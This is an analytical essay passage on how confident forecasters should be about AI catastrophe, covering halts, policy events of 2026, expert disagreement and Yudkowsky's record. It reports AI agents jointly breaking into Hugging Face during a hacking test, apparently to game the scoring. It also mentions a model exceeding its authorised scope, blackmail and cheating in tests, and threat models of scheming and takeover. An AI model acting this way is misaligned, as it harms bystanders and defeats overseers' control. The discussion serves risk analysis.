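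Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI reported that it did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

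The incident is evidence for the first step of MIRI's argument. OpenAI had not trained its agents to attack a bystander, yet hundreds of them did so together, and OpenAI did not know for a week. The incident is weaker evidence for the second step. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring worked. That aim is narrow and short-term, closer to reward hacking than to a plan for lasting power. A pessimist can answer that a narrow aim might be enough in a much more capable system.

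In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research themselves) mitigated ten target alignment failures. This is the most direct support so far for the hope that AI labour can help with alignment. But the researchers had definite targets, while MIRI worries about failures that nobody has identified and that a hostile system would try to hide. A commenter discussing this kind of automated research also warned that once AI systems regularly produce better research than people, people may no longer be able to tell how good it is or whether the systems are really trying.

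The next month, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised. So one of the best-funded developers still could not make a new model reliably stay within its limits. But its tests revealed the fault before release, because the model either did not try to hide it or failed to.

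Neither side regards any of this as decisive, because both expected a mixture of good and bad behaviour from systems that are too weak to take over. Barnett and colleagues complain that this expectation makes the pessimists' theory impossible to test, which is partly fair. If misbehaviour in current systems raises the probability of dangerous aims, good behaviour must lower it, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose a pessimist puts the probability of dangerous aims at 95 per cent. She thinks current models had an 80 per cent chance of showing no serious scheming if she is right, and a 98 per cent chance if she is wrong. Seeing no serious scheming should then lower her estimate only to 94 per cent.

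In 2026, Greenblatt tried to reconstruct how his views had changed. He thought that in 2024 he would have given only about a 2 per cent chance that models as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would be schemers, so the lack of clear scheming since then had not surprised him much. He had wrongly expected companies not to release models that obviously cheat at their tasks, because he thought the cheating would be easy to train away. He now considered the technical problem somewhat easier at a given level of capability, but expected AI companies to handle it worse. He attributed perhaps a third of the risk to systems that scheme before AI makes human experts obsolete, and the rest to more capable systems that nobody has yet observed.

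## Whether society will stop or slow down in time

A forecaster can be almost certain that superintelligence would kill everyone but much less certain that everyone will die, because people might not build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which is that extinction follows if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". The book's title leaves out the qualifications about techniques and understanding.

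Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 98 per cent if somebody builds superintelligence, and the chance of a lasting halt at 20 per cent. If she ignores other routes to catastrophe, her overall estimate is 0.8 × 98, or about 78 per cent. The last column below shows the highest chance of a halt at which her overall estimate could still reach 95 per cent.

| Risk if somebody builds superintelligence | Overall risk, with a 20% chance of a lasting halt | Largest chance of a halt that allows 95% overall |
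|---|---|---|
| 95% | 76% | None |
| 97% | 78% | 2.1% |
| 98% | 78% | 3.1% |
| 99% | 79% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 80% | 5.0% |

No amount of certainty about AI makes up for a one-in-five chance of a halt.

A temporary delay matters too, because the book's claim covers only superintelligence built with roughly today's understanding. Suppose a lasting halt is impossible, but there is a 30 per cent chance of a delay long enough for researchers to reduce the risk from 98 to 70 per cent. The overall estimate is then 90 per cent. To be near-certain of catastrophe, a forecaster has to be nearly sure that there will be no lasting halt and that any delay will be too short to help much.

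Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose a halt that might last decades, though they say the political will for it does not yet exist. Campaigning for something is consistent with giving it a 3 per cent chance.

### Christiano's figures with and without policy

In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent with realistic efforts to avoid it, and at perhaps 50 per cent with no policy effort. He was answering someone who had said 95 per cent, and he thought the difference between 50 and 95 was a real disagreement. He felt he had very little idea how serious the problem would be, and no argument had persuaded him that takeover was a strong default. He suggested that someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might double his figures, which would raise the 22 per cent to 44.

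The two figures also depend on different conditions. The other person explained that the 95 per cent assumed that whatever measures people tried had proved insufficient. Survival would then take luck, almost by definition, so the figure doesn't show how likely the measures are to fail. Christiano found his own condition ambiguous, because it is hard to separate policy from a company's ordinary wish to make a good product. He thought that this wish, with some concern from staff and managers, might be enough to prevent a takeover. If nobody ever made any effort of any kind, he put the probability of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80 to 90 per cent.

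Lowering the probability of takeover from 50 to 22 per cent divides the odds by about 3.5. If realistic efforts divided the odds by that factor whatever the starting probability, a forecaster who gave 95 per cent without them would give 84 per cent with them. To give 95 per cent with them, she would have to start at 98.5 per cent or expect the efforts to achieve almost nothing.

### What a halt would have to control

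The other person in that exchange was pessimistic about policy partly for technical reasons. If a small team could reach superintelligence in secret with a few graphics processors, governments could prevent it only with "massive and draconian" measures, and nobody was preparing any. If building superintelligence takes more than that, milder measures might be enough.

Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Inspectors could enforce these limits because the most advanced AI now needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Scher and colleagues think the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that better algorithms could undermine it.

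If Byrnes is right that one gaming card will be enough for superintelligence, inspectors who count data-centre chips will eventually miss a project that can build it. A forecaster could therefore justify near-certainty that no halt would last by assuming that superintelligence will come to need very little hardware, but her forecast would again depend on a disputed view of takeoff. Without that assumption, she would need political reasons to think that no halt would last.

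Partial halts would produce shorter delays. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### How long a delay would have to be

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but he calls current models a "gold mine" of such lessons. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) answers that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks a sufficient slowdown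 probably requires an international agreement.

Yudkowsky may expect even many years to be too few, though this comes from two other people's accounts of his view, which conflict. Shlegeris understood him to believe that humanity would fail even with a ten-year pause in which people could use AGI to help align superintelligence. Another participant in the discussion, who is sympathetic to MIRI, thought Shlegeris had misread him, and that Yudkowsky would probably still bet against humanity but think its odds noticeably better. This participant expected Yudkowsky to doubt that researchers would do the work needed to keep AGI under control for that long, and to think that part of the missing work is "technical philosophy", which AI companies are not on course to do and which might take more than ten years even with careful help from AI.

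The participant believed that this philosophical work needs a lot of serial time, because each step depends on the one before and extra workers hardly speed it up. Suppose alignment would take human researchers 50 years, and a fifth of that is serial thinking that AI cannot accelerate. The work would then take at least ten years, however many AI researchers helped with the rest. When Greenblatt compares two months of AI labour with eight years of work by 10,000 experts, he assumes that AI can speed up the serial part too.

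The participant was about 60 per cent confident that such work is necessary and that people can hand only part of it to AI. Even if a ten-year pause were certain to fail in that case and left a 35 per cent risk otherwise, the total risk would be 74 per cent.

The participant also thought it would be crazy to put the chance that people need a great deal of serial time below 15 per cent, and that even 15 per cent made an indefinite pause "basically necessary". Shlegeris objected that a measure is necessary only if there is no chance of success without it, and that other measures might work in the remaining 85 per cent of cases. Somebody else argued that humanity could reasonably spend a thousand years on alignment before going further. Shlegeris replied that this might be ideal, but a ten-year pause could still be the best practical aim. The length of time it would be wise to wait can differ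 from the minimum needed to have a chance.

### Whether visible danger brings regulation

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, described how a gradual takeoff might go well. In his scenario, capabilities improve quickly, but no jump is much bigger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so researchers know roughly what the next systems will be able to do. Before any system can take over, politicians pass laws that let governments monitor computing power and software. AI companies then spend billions on safety to pass audits and win public trust. Barnett put the chance of a sudden takeover that kills everyone below 10%.

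In Barnett's story, though, competition eventually pushes people to automate management along with everything else, which gives AI systems effective control of the world while humans retire in comfort. If people could not reverse this, the loss of control would be permanent, and he gave a higher probability to disempowerment in that broader sense.

Another reply in the same discussion listed eight ways in which humanity might survive. One was that there could be many warning shots, because an AI system might attempt a takeover that it had little chance of winning. A few such disasters might persuade the world to ban AGI. The writer of a third reply gave at least a 99 per cent chance that people would keep investing in control as much as recent experience seems to call for, a 65 per cent chance that this would be enough because no sudden change would defeat it, and a 70 per cent chance that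 politics would then go well. Together these give a 45 per cent chance of a good outcome. The writer warned against taking the figures too seriously, but the argument describes a way to survive that doesn't depend on a ban.

Pessimists answer that there have already been warnings and companies have kept building. Legislation is also slow. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act.

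So far, however, the warning incidents have done little damage. Amodei acknowledges that the July attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and cost little. Governments that ignore small incidents might still react to a large one, as they have with other technologies. The pessimists' better argument is that a fast takeoff could leave only weeks between the first large disaster and an AI system that can defeat humanity.

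### How the events of 2026 should change the estimate

Someone might have begun 2026 with 95 per cent confidence that nobody would act. If she meant that no company would slow down at all, she was wrong. But her forecast depends on the claim that nobody will bring about a halt or a sufficient delay. Her odds on that were 19:1, and each event should move them according to how much likelier it was if sufficient action is coming than if it is not. The ratios below are rough judgements of that likelihood, and a ratio below 1 makes her more confident that nobody will do enough.

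| Event in 2026 | Ratio | 95% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | 1.1 | 95% |
| OpenAI's training pause, September | 1.5 | 93% |
| Amodei's call to slow down and Altman's agreement, September | 1.5 | 93% |
| Voluntary White House accord and Trump's refusal to slow AI, September | 0.7 | 96% |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September to November | 1.2 | 94% |
| Democratic victories in Congress, November | 1.5 | 93% |
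| New frontier models from three companies, November | 0.8 | 96% |
| Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's call for limits, 30 November | 1.3 | 94% |

The letter should hardly change her forecast. Development continued after people called for a pause in 2023, and after tens of thousands signed a statement in late 2025 asking for a prohibition on superintelligence.

OpenAI's pause is stronger evidence because it required a sacrifice. According to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and no law required it to. But OpenAI had just had several failures of its own, and the pause was short. By 19 November, Zvi had listed new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This roughly fits a pessimist's forecast that reactions would be brief and inadequate.

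Amodei's September essay supports the gradualists more directly. He wrote that he had changed his mind about the pace of development because AI had begun to speed up its own improvement and because the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. So a failure by systems too weak to take over helped change a leading developer's public position, as Barnett's story requires. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that even its best safety standards are "woefully inadequate".

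The American government gave her more reason for confidence. The accord that Trump and the company heads signed in September consists largely of voluntary measures. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump favours "self-policing". He has since opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She presumably expected this, so it should raise her estimate only slightly.

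A global halt would need the United States and China to cooperate, so any channel between them is valuable. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and to set up a line for reporting incidents. In November, according to VOA, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but did not put this in writing. An agreement to halt development would be much harder to reach. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

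The congressional elections may matter more. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, though some of them were probably thinking of electricity bills. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

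The most ambitious bill so far would pause work on AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. Both versions of the bill are still in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace an AI company's whole research staff in 2027, before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

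On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*), which makes it better evidence of restraint than a pause after an accident would be. Smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), but Anthropic may extend the delay in January.

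Lifland has modelled how long these measures would delay AI progress. He estimates that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff, would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei also wants a law that imposes a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Even these delays are well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for, though his proposed law would also let regulators block unsafe models.

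OpenAI published its own proposal hours after Anthropic's announcement. It would limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new level of capability. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* points out that the proposal mentions no law or government role. Amodei thinks only a law can ensure that every company complies.

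Multiplying all eight ratios would lower the forecaster's 95 per cent to 85. But that counts some evidence more than once, because OpenAI's pause, Amodei's essay and the November announcements were all partly reactions to the same incidents. If she treats those three rows as a single event with a ratio of 1.5, her figure falls only to 92 per cent. If she puts the risk of catastrophe at 98 per cent once somebody builds superintelligence, her overall estimate falls from 93 per cent at the start of the year to between 84 and 90.

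## Whether expert disagreement and the forecast's own record should lower it

Suppose a forecaster has worked through the arguments about takeoff, aims and politics and puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 97 per cent. She knows that several colleagues who have studied the same arguments for just as long put it at 20 per cent. Philosophers call such colleagues epistemic peers, meaning people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Philosophers disagree about how far she should move her estimate towards theirs.

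### How far a peer's opinion should move her

In a well-known 2007 example from David Christensen, two friends work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have done this often and have been right equally often. This time one gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become less confident, including the one who got it right.

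This is the conciliatory view, which Adam Elga made precise in the same year. He asked what chance the forecaster would have given herself of being right before she thought the question through, if she had known only that she and this adviser would disagree. Once they do disagree, she should have that same confidence that she is the one who is right. If the adviser is her peer, that chance is one half.

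If she gives equal weight to her own 97 per cent and her peer's 20 per cent, her new estimate is 58.5 per cent. Some forecasters prefer to average odds geometrically, which gives more weight to figures near 0 or 100. Her odds are about 32:1 and her peer's are 1:4. The square root of their product is about 2.8:1, or 74 per cent.

| Peers who say 20% | Average of all the probabilities | Geometric average of all the odds |
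|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.5% | 74% |
| 2 | 46% | 56% |
| 4 | 35% | 40% |
| 9 | 28% | 29% |

None of these figures amounts to near-certainty. To stay at 95 per cent after averaging with one peer, she would have to weight her own judgement about 8 times as heavily as the peer's if she averages odds, and about 37 times as heavily if she averages probabilities.

Averaging forecasts makes sense only if everyone has much the same evidence. Suppose a forecaster and her peer both started at 10 per cent, then found entirely separate evidence that took her to 97 and him to 20. His evidence also points towards catastrophe, so combining it with hers should take them both to almost 99 per cent. But most of the arguments about AI catastrophe are public, and both sides have read them.

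Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores how good the original evidence is. If the arguments support 97 per cent and her peer has misjudged them, the conciliatory view still requires her to move as far as he does. Kelly thinks that the person who judged the evidence correctly should move less. But he counts the peer's opinion as evidence too, and accepts that the opinions of many independent peers can outweigh almost anything else. On his view she can stay close to 97 per cent only if the arguments are as strong as she thinks, and her peers deny that they are.

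She might instead say that the evidence permits both answers. Roger White argued against this view in 2005, asking why, if the evidence supports two opposite beliefs equally well, we shouldn't just take a pill that produces one of them at random. Defenders of the view, such as Miriam Schoenfield, reply that people can reasonably have different standards for judging evidence, for instance in how far they trust long theoretical arguments. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people cannot disagree if they start with the same probabilities and have common knowledge of one another's rationality and current estimates. The theorem doesn't apply to people who start with different probabilities, as they may if their standards for judging evidence differ.

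The same evidence can plausibly support somewhat different forecasts, but going from 20 to 97 per cent multiplies the odds by 129. If the evidence permits both, it constrains opinion very little, and a forecaster at 97 per cent can no longer say that her colleagues at 20 per cent have made a mistake. She would also have to be sure that she has applied her own standards correctly, and such a large disagreement gives her a reason to check.

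Many able philosophers reject the conciliatory view, so the view itself implies that its supporters should be less sure of it.

### Who counts as a peer

Elga noticed that his rule rarely applies neatly to large disputes. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so each already thinks the other is a poor judge of such matters. A near-certain forecaster could likewise say that people who put the risk at 20 per cent are wrong about takeoff, evolution and the competence of governments, and are therefore not her peers. Christensen would not allow this if her opinion of them rests on the reasoning in dispute, because he thinks she needs an independent reason to trust her own judgment over theirs.

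In his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky argues against deferring to experts by default. He thinks people should ask whether the experts' institutions reward them for being right. He would not try to outguess the price of a heavily traded share, because anyone who could would already have made money from it and moved the price. But he was willing to disagree with the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money, because its officials did not profit from being right and several economists he trusted agreed with him.

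This is a fair reason to discount the AI Impacts survey, because nobody pays machine learning researchers to estimate the risk of extinction accurately, and many of them earn their living by advancing AI. It is a much weaker reason to discount Christiano, Shlegeris, Greenblatt or Carlsmith, who have worked on the risk for years and have little to gain from understating it. Nobody rewards MIRI's staff for accurate probabilities either.

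Gregory Lewis, a doctor and biosecurity researcher, defended epistemic modesty at length in 2017. He recommends that a person keep two estimates, one based on her own assessment and an all-things-considered one that gives her view no more weight than that of any other equally able judge. She can keep developing and defending the first while acting on the second, which answers the worry that modesty would stop people from having new ideas. On his account, a researcher could honestly say that her own analysis gives 97 per cent but that she believes the probability is much lower.

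Her peers may also have adjusted their forecasts to take account of other people's opinions. If a peer's own analysis gave 10 per cent, and they raised it to 20 because of the pessimists' opinions, averaging that 20 with 97 counts the pessimists twice.

A good forecasting record would be an independent reason to trust one side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looked for one in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On those, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk.

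Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts had given them 24.6 per cent. For AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent. Yudkowsky and Christiano had publicly compared forecasts on nearly the same question, with Yudkowsky above 16 per cent and Christiano at 8. The result therefore favours Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1, but it concerns how fast AI would learn mathematics, which has little to do with what goals AI systems will have.

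Records like these give her some reason to discount superforecasters who think the risk is tiny, but not to rank herself far above the specialists who put it at 20 or 35 per cent.

### What people disagree about

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in the spring of 2023. The institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and learned to summarise each other's arguments well.

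The two groups hardly converged. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI, not because of anything the sceptics had said. The study also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, including extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years but not a loss of control that left a large population alive.

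Scholars in adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't often give up their theories either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 per cent of participants said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said nobody's had, and about 41 per cent said it was complicated.

The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

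Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to how soon AI will far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group trusted such arguments more, and started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. Those who argue that more than one credence can be permissible have these differences in standards of evidence in mind.

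The concerned group's final median was 20 per cent, so a person at 97 per cent would have been an outlier even among them. Measured in odds, her forecast is much further from theirs than theirs had moved in eight weeks. But those participants would find it hard to argue that she should move towards them because they disagree with her. If they had taken the geometric mean of their odds and the sceptics', they would have ended at 1.7 per cent. Anyone who thinks she should defer to people at 20 per cent has to explain why those people need not defer to the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Part of an answer is that the superforecasters have a poor record on AI progress.

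Superforecasters and experts also differed about timing in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly, which can show whether such gaps close. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the institute's survey round on AGI timelines, which for the first time repeated a question from the summer of 2025.

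*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, and the premises behind each, from what guests had said on Lex Fridman's podcast. Of these conclusions, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The models then compared every pessimistic argument with every optimistic one by a different speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, nobody could consistently accept both conclusions.

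For each pair, the models looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. The last column of the table below shows how common each type of premise was in the arguments.

| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
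| What is desirable | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that gradual development and countermeasures would keep it manageable. Both considered extinction unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI capabilities will advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a failure.

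Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and real opponents might have resolved some of these disagreements in conversation. Still, the result fits the earlier study well, and both suggest that the dispute is mainly a model disagreement, so a forecaster can't dismiss her peers as simply caring less about extinction.

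In the survey at Soares's Harvard talk, the median estimate rose from about 50 to 70 per cent, but responses varied with how much people already knew about the subject. The talk lasted about 13 minutes, and a moderated conversation and audience questions followed. Kestin and Soares report that 29 of the 89 people moved up, 6 moved down and the rest did not change their answer. Nine of the 15 who knew a little about the subject beforehand moved up and none moved down, while two of the 10 who called themselves experts moved down and none moved up.

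Ten people are too few to show that experts find the case weaker, and experts had presumably heard it already. People who knew more about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who knew less before the event, and the difference appeared only afterwards. Newcomers may have learned something important, or they may not yet have heard the best replies.

### Selection effects

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the professional forecaster Nuño Sempere says he thinks many people who find the case for catastrophe overwhelming have seen a lopsided set of arguments. He observes that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments for the danger, while no comparable community has spent as long looking for arguments against it, because people who find the idea absurd usually go and do something else. Anyone who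 weighs the published arguments will therefore find the case for danger more polished, whether or not it is true. A forecaster in his group compares this with Christian apologists, who have a ready answer to every common objection because they have worked on the subject far longer than their critics.

Sempere adds a social version of the argument, noting that people often become more worried about AI when they move to the San Francisco Bay Area. He also distrusted a youth camp he had taken part in because it separated people from their ordinary lives while exposing them to unusual ideas. Isolation makes people more receptive to both true and false beliefs. He is also wary of concepts developed before modern language models, such as an AI with a single fixed goal. He put the chance of doom by 2070 at around 10 per cent and thought estimates of 70 or 80 per cent were probably just wrong.

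Selection effects make arguments weaker evidence than they appear. Four pieces of evidence would raise an estimate from 10 to 90 per cent if each were three times as likely to turn up in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. But clever people who search for alarming arguments may often find convincing ones even in a safe world. If each piece were therefore only one and a half times as likely in the dangerous world, all four together would raise the estimate only to 36 per cent.

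The origin of a belief doesn't show that it is false. The same discussion includes the concession that defenders of evolution had better-developed arguments than creationists and were right. Selection also works in the other direction, because people who think AI is very dangerous may refuse to help build it, leaving the industry with people who worry less. Sempere's complaint that nobody works on the opposing case is weaker now that Belrose, Pope, Thorstad and others have published detailed criticism. A forecaster whose view hasn't changed after reading that criticism has less reason to suspect that her view is a product of selection, though she still has some, because she may have learned to think about AI from the pessimists first.

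### Yudkowsky's record

Many people with very high estimates rely partly on Yudkowsky's judgement. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2022 that they should rely on it less, because Yudkowsky's earlier predictions about dramatic technologies had a mixed record:

- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest and thought it would probably cause human extinction.
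- In 2001 he thought that his own small team might build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a sudden takeoff from a small project with clever algorithms and fairly little computing power. The leading systems have instead come from large companies with enormous amounts of it.

Garfinkel openly concentrated on Yudkowsky's failures because he thought Yudkowsky's admirers already knew the successes. He was concerned that the mistakes seemed alike, since each time abstract reasoning had led Yudkowsky to a confident and dramatic conclusion about a technology that did not yet exist.

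Yudkowsky's defenders reply that nobody should hold a 20-year-old's predictions against him decades later, especially since he has disowned much of what he wrote then. They point out that he took AGI seriously when most experts dismissed it, and that better algorithms account for a good share of AI's progress. Critics answer that the futurist Ray Kurzweil also foresaw powerful AI, without predicting doom, so being right about that does little to support Yudkowsky's more specific claims.

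Yudkowsky's early failures deserve only modest weight. The 2008 debate matters more, because by then he was defending much of the view of AI that his later pessimism drew on. His record doesn't refute an argument that readers can check for themselves. But when an argument depends on an insight into the nature of intelligence that he finds hard to communicate, readers have to take part of it on trust. His record then matters, and it isn't good enough to justify raising an estimate from 80 to 97 per cent.

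### Whether evidence could count against the forecast

Barnett and colleagues object more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory explains events only after they happen. Language models are friendlier than the theory would suggest, yet its defenders treat this as almost no evidence against it, because models with many different hidden goals could act friendly. The essay compares this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but unreasonable to believe without specific evidence.

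Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence including Claude's blackmail in tests, its cheating at programming, and the chatbot Grok's praise of Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is recognisably human, so it counts against the claim that training produces alien drives. That is a reasonable point about the word "alien", but it is less reassuring than they suggest because, as a reader replied under their essay, an ordinary human with superhuman power would also be dangerous.

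Other replies explain why evidence for the forecast is lacking. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* argues that an AI system would be unlikely to attempt a takeover unless it knew it could succeed, so both sides should expect today's systems to behave well. A commenter adds that some of these arguments are logical, not empirical. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a much cleverer AI could presumably think of it too, even if no current model does. When researchers demonstrate such behaviour in a laboratory, sceptics call the set-up artificial. Nobody should run the decisive experiment, which would be to give a superintelligence a real chance to kill everyone.

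All this explains why evidence is scarce but does not make up for the lack of it. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* accepts that an untestable claim can be true, and says that a person's estimate then depends largely on their starting point and on how they weigh theory against observation. An untestable claim cannot gain support by passing tests, so near-certainty would have to come from the argument alone. The arguments about what AI systems will want are nothing like the mathematical proofs that can justify that much confidence.

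One defence is that the problem of testability applies to both sides, because events that both expected can't support either. That is right when the two theories make identical predictions. But when one theory allows many outcomes and the other only a few, the more specific theory gains support each time it is right. The pessimists also can't claim much credit for having predicted reward hacking. Another commenter under the essay points to a 1998 experiment in which a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal rode in circles, because its designers had rewarded it for approaching the goal and had not penalised it for riding away.

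The two sides disagree about some things that people could observe before any catastrophe. The predictions below follow from views described in earlier sections, though an individual forecaster might reject some of them.

| Question | What a near-certain forecaster should expect | What her critics should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Do remedies for misbehaviour in one generation of models still work in the next? | Often not, and new kinds of failure keep appearing | Mostly, with ordinary repairs |
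| Do AI systems scheme before they surpass top human experts? | Probably, if she expects scheming to start early | Probably not |
| Can AI systems do alignment research that later proves sound on stronger systems? | Rarely | Regularly |
| Do people go on correcting systems that can sometimes resist control? | Briefly, if at all | For years |
| Does capability jump by two years' progress at once? | Probably, if her case depends on a discontinuity | Probably not |
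| Does a serious incident lead to lasting limits on AI development? | No | Yes, in at least the leading countries |

Forecasters are already working on part of the last question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked its panel when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

If each of the critics' predictions were twice as likely to come true if they are right about AI as if she is, five independent successes would lower her estimate from 97 to 50 per cent. Real results would not be independent, so they would lower it less. One of the best questions that Rosenberg and colleagues expected to be answered by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical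 pair. The sceptics had said that real demonstrations of danger would persuade them more than theory, so the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 should already have raised their estimates somewhat.

A near-certain forecaster can also decline to make any of these predictions because she expects the fatal difference to appear only when an AI system is able to overpower humanity. Nothing that happened before then would count for or against her forecast.
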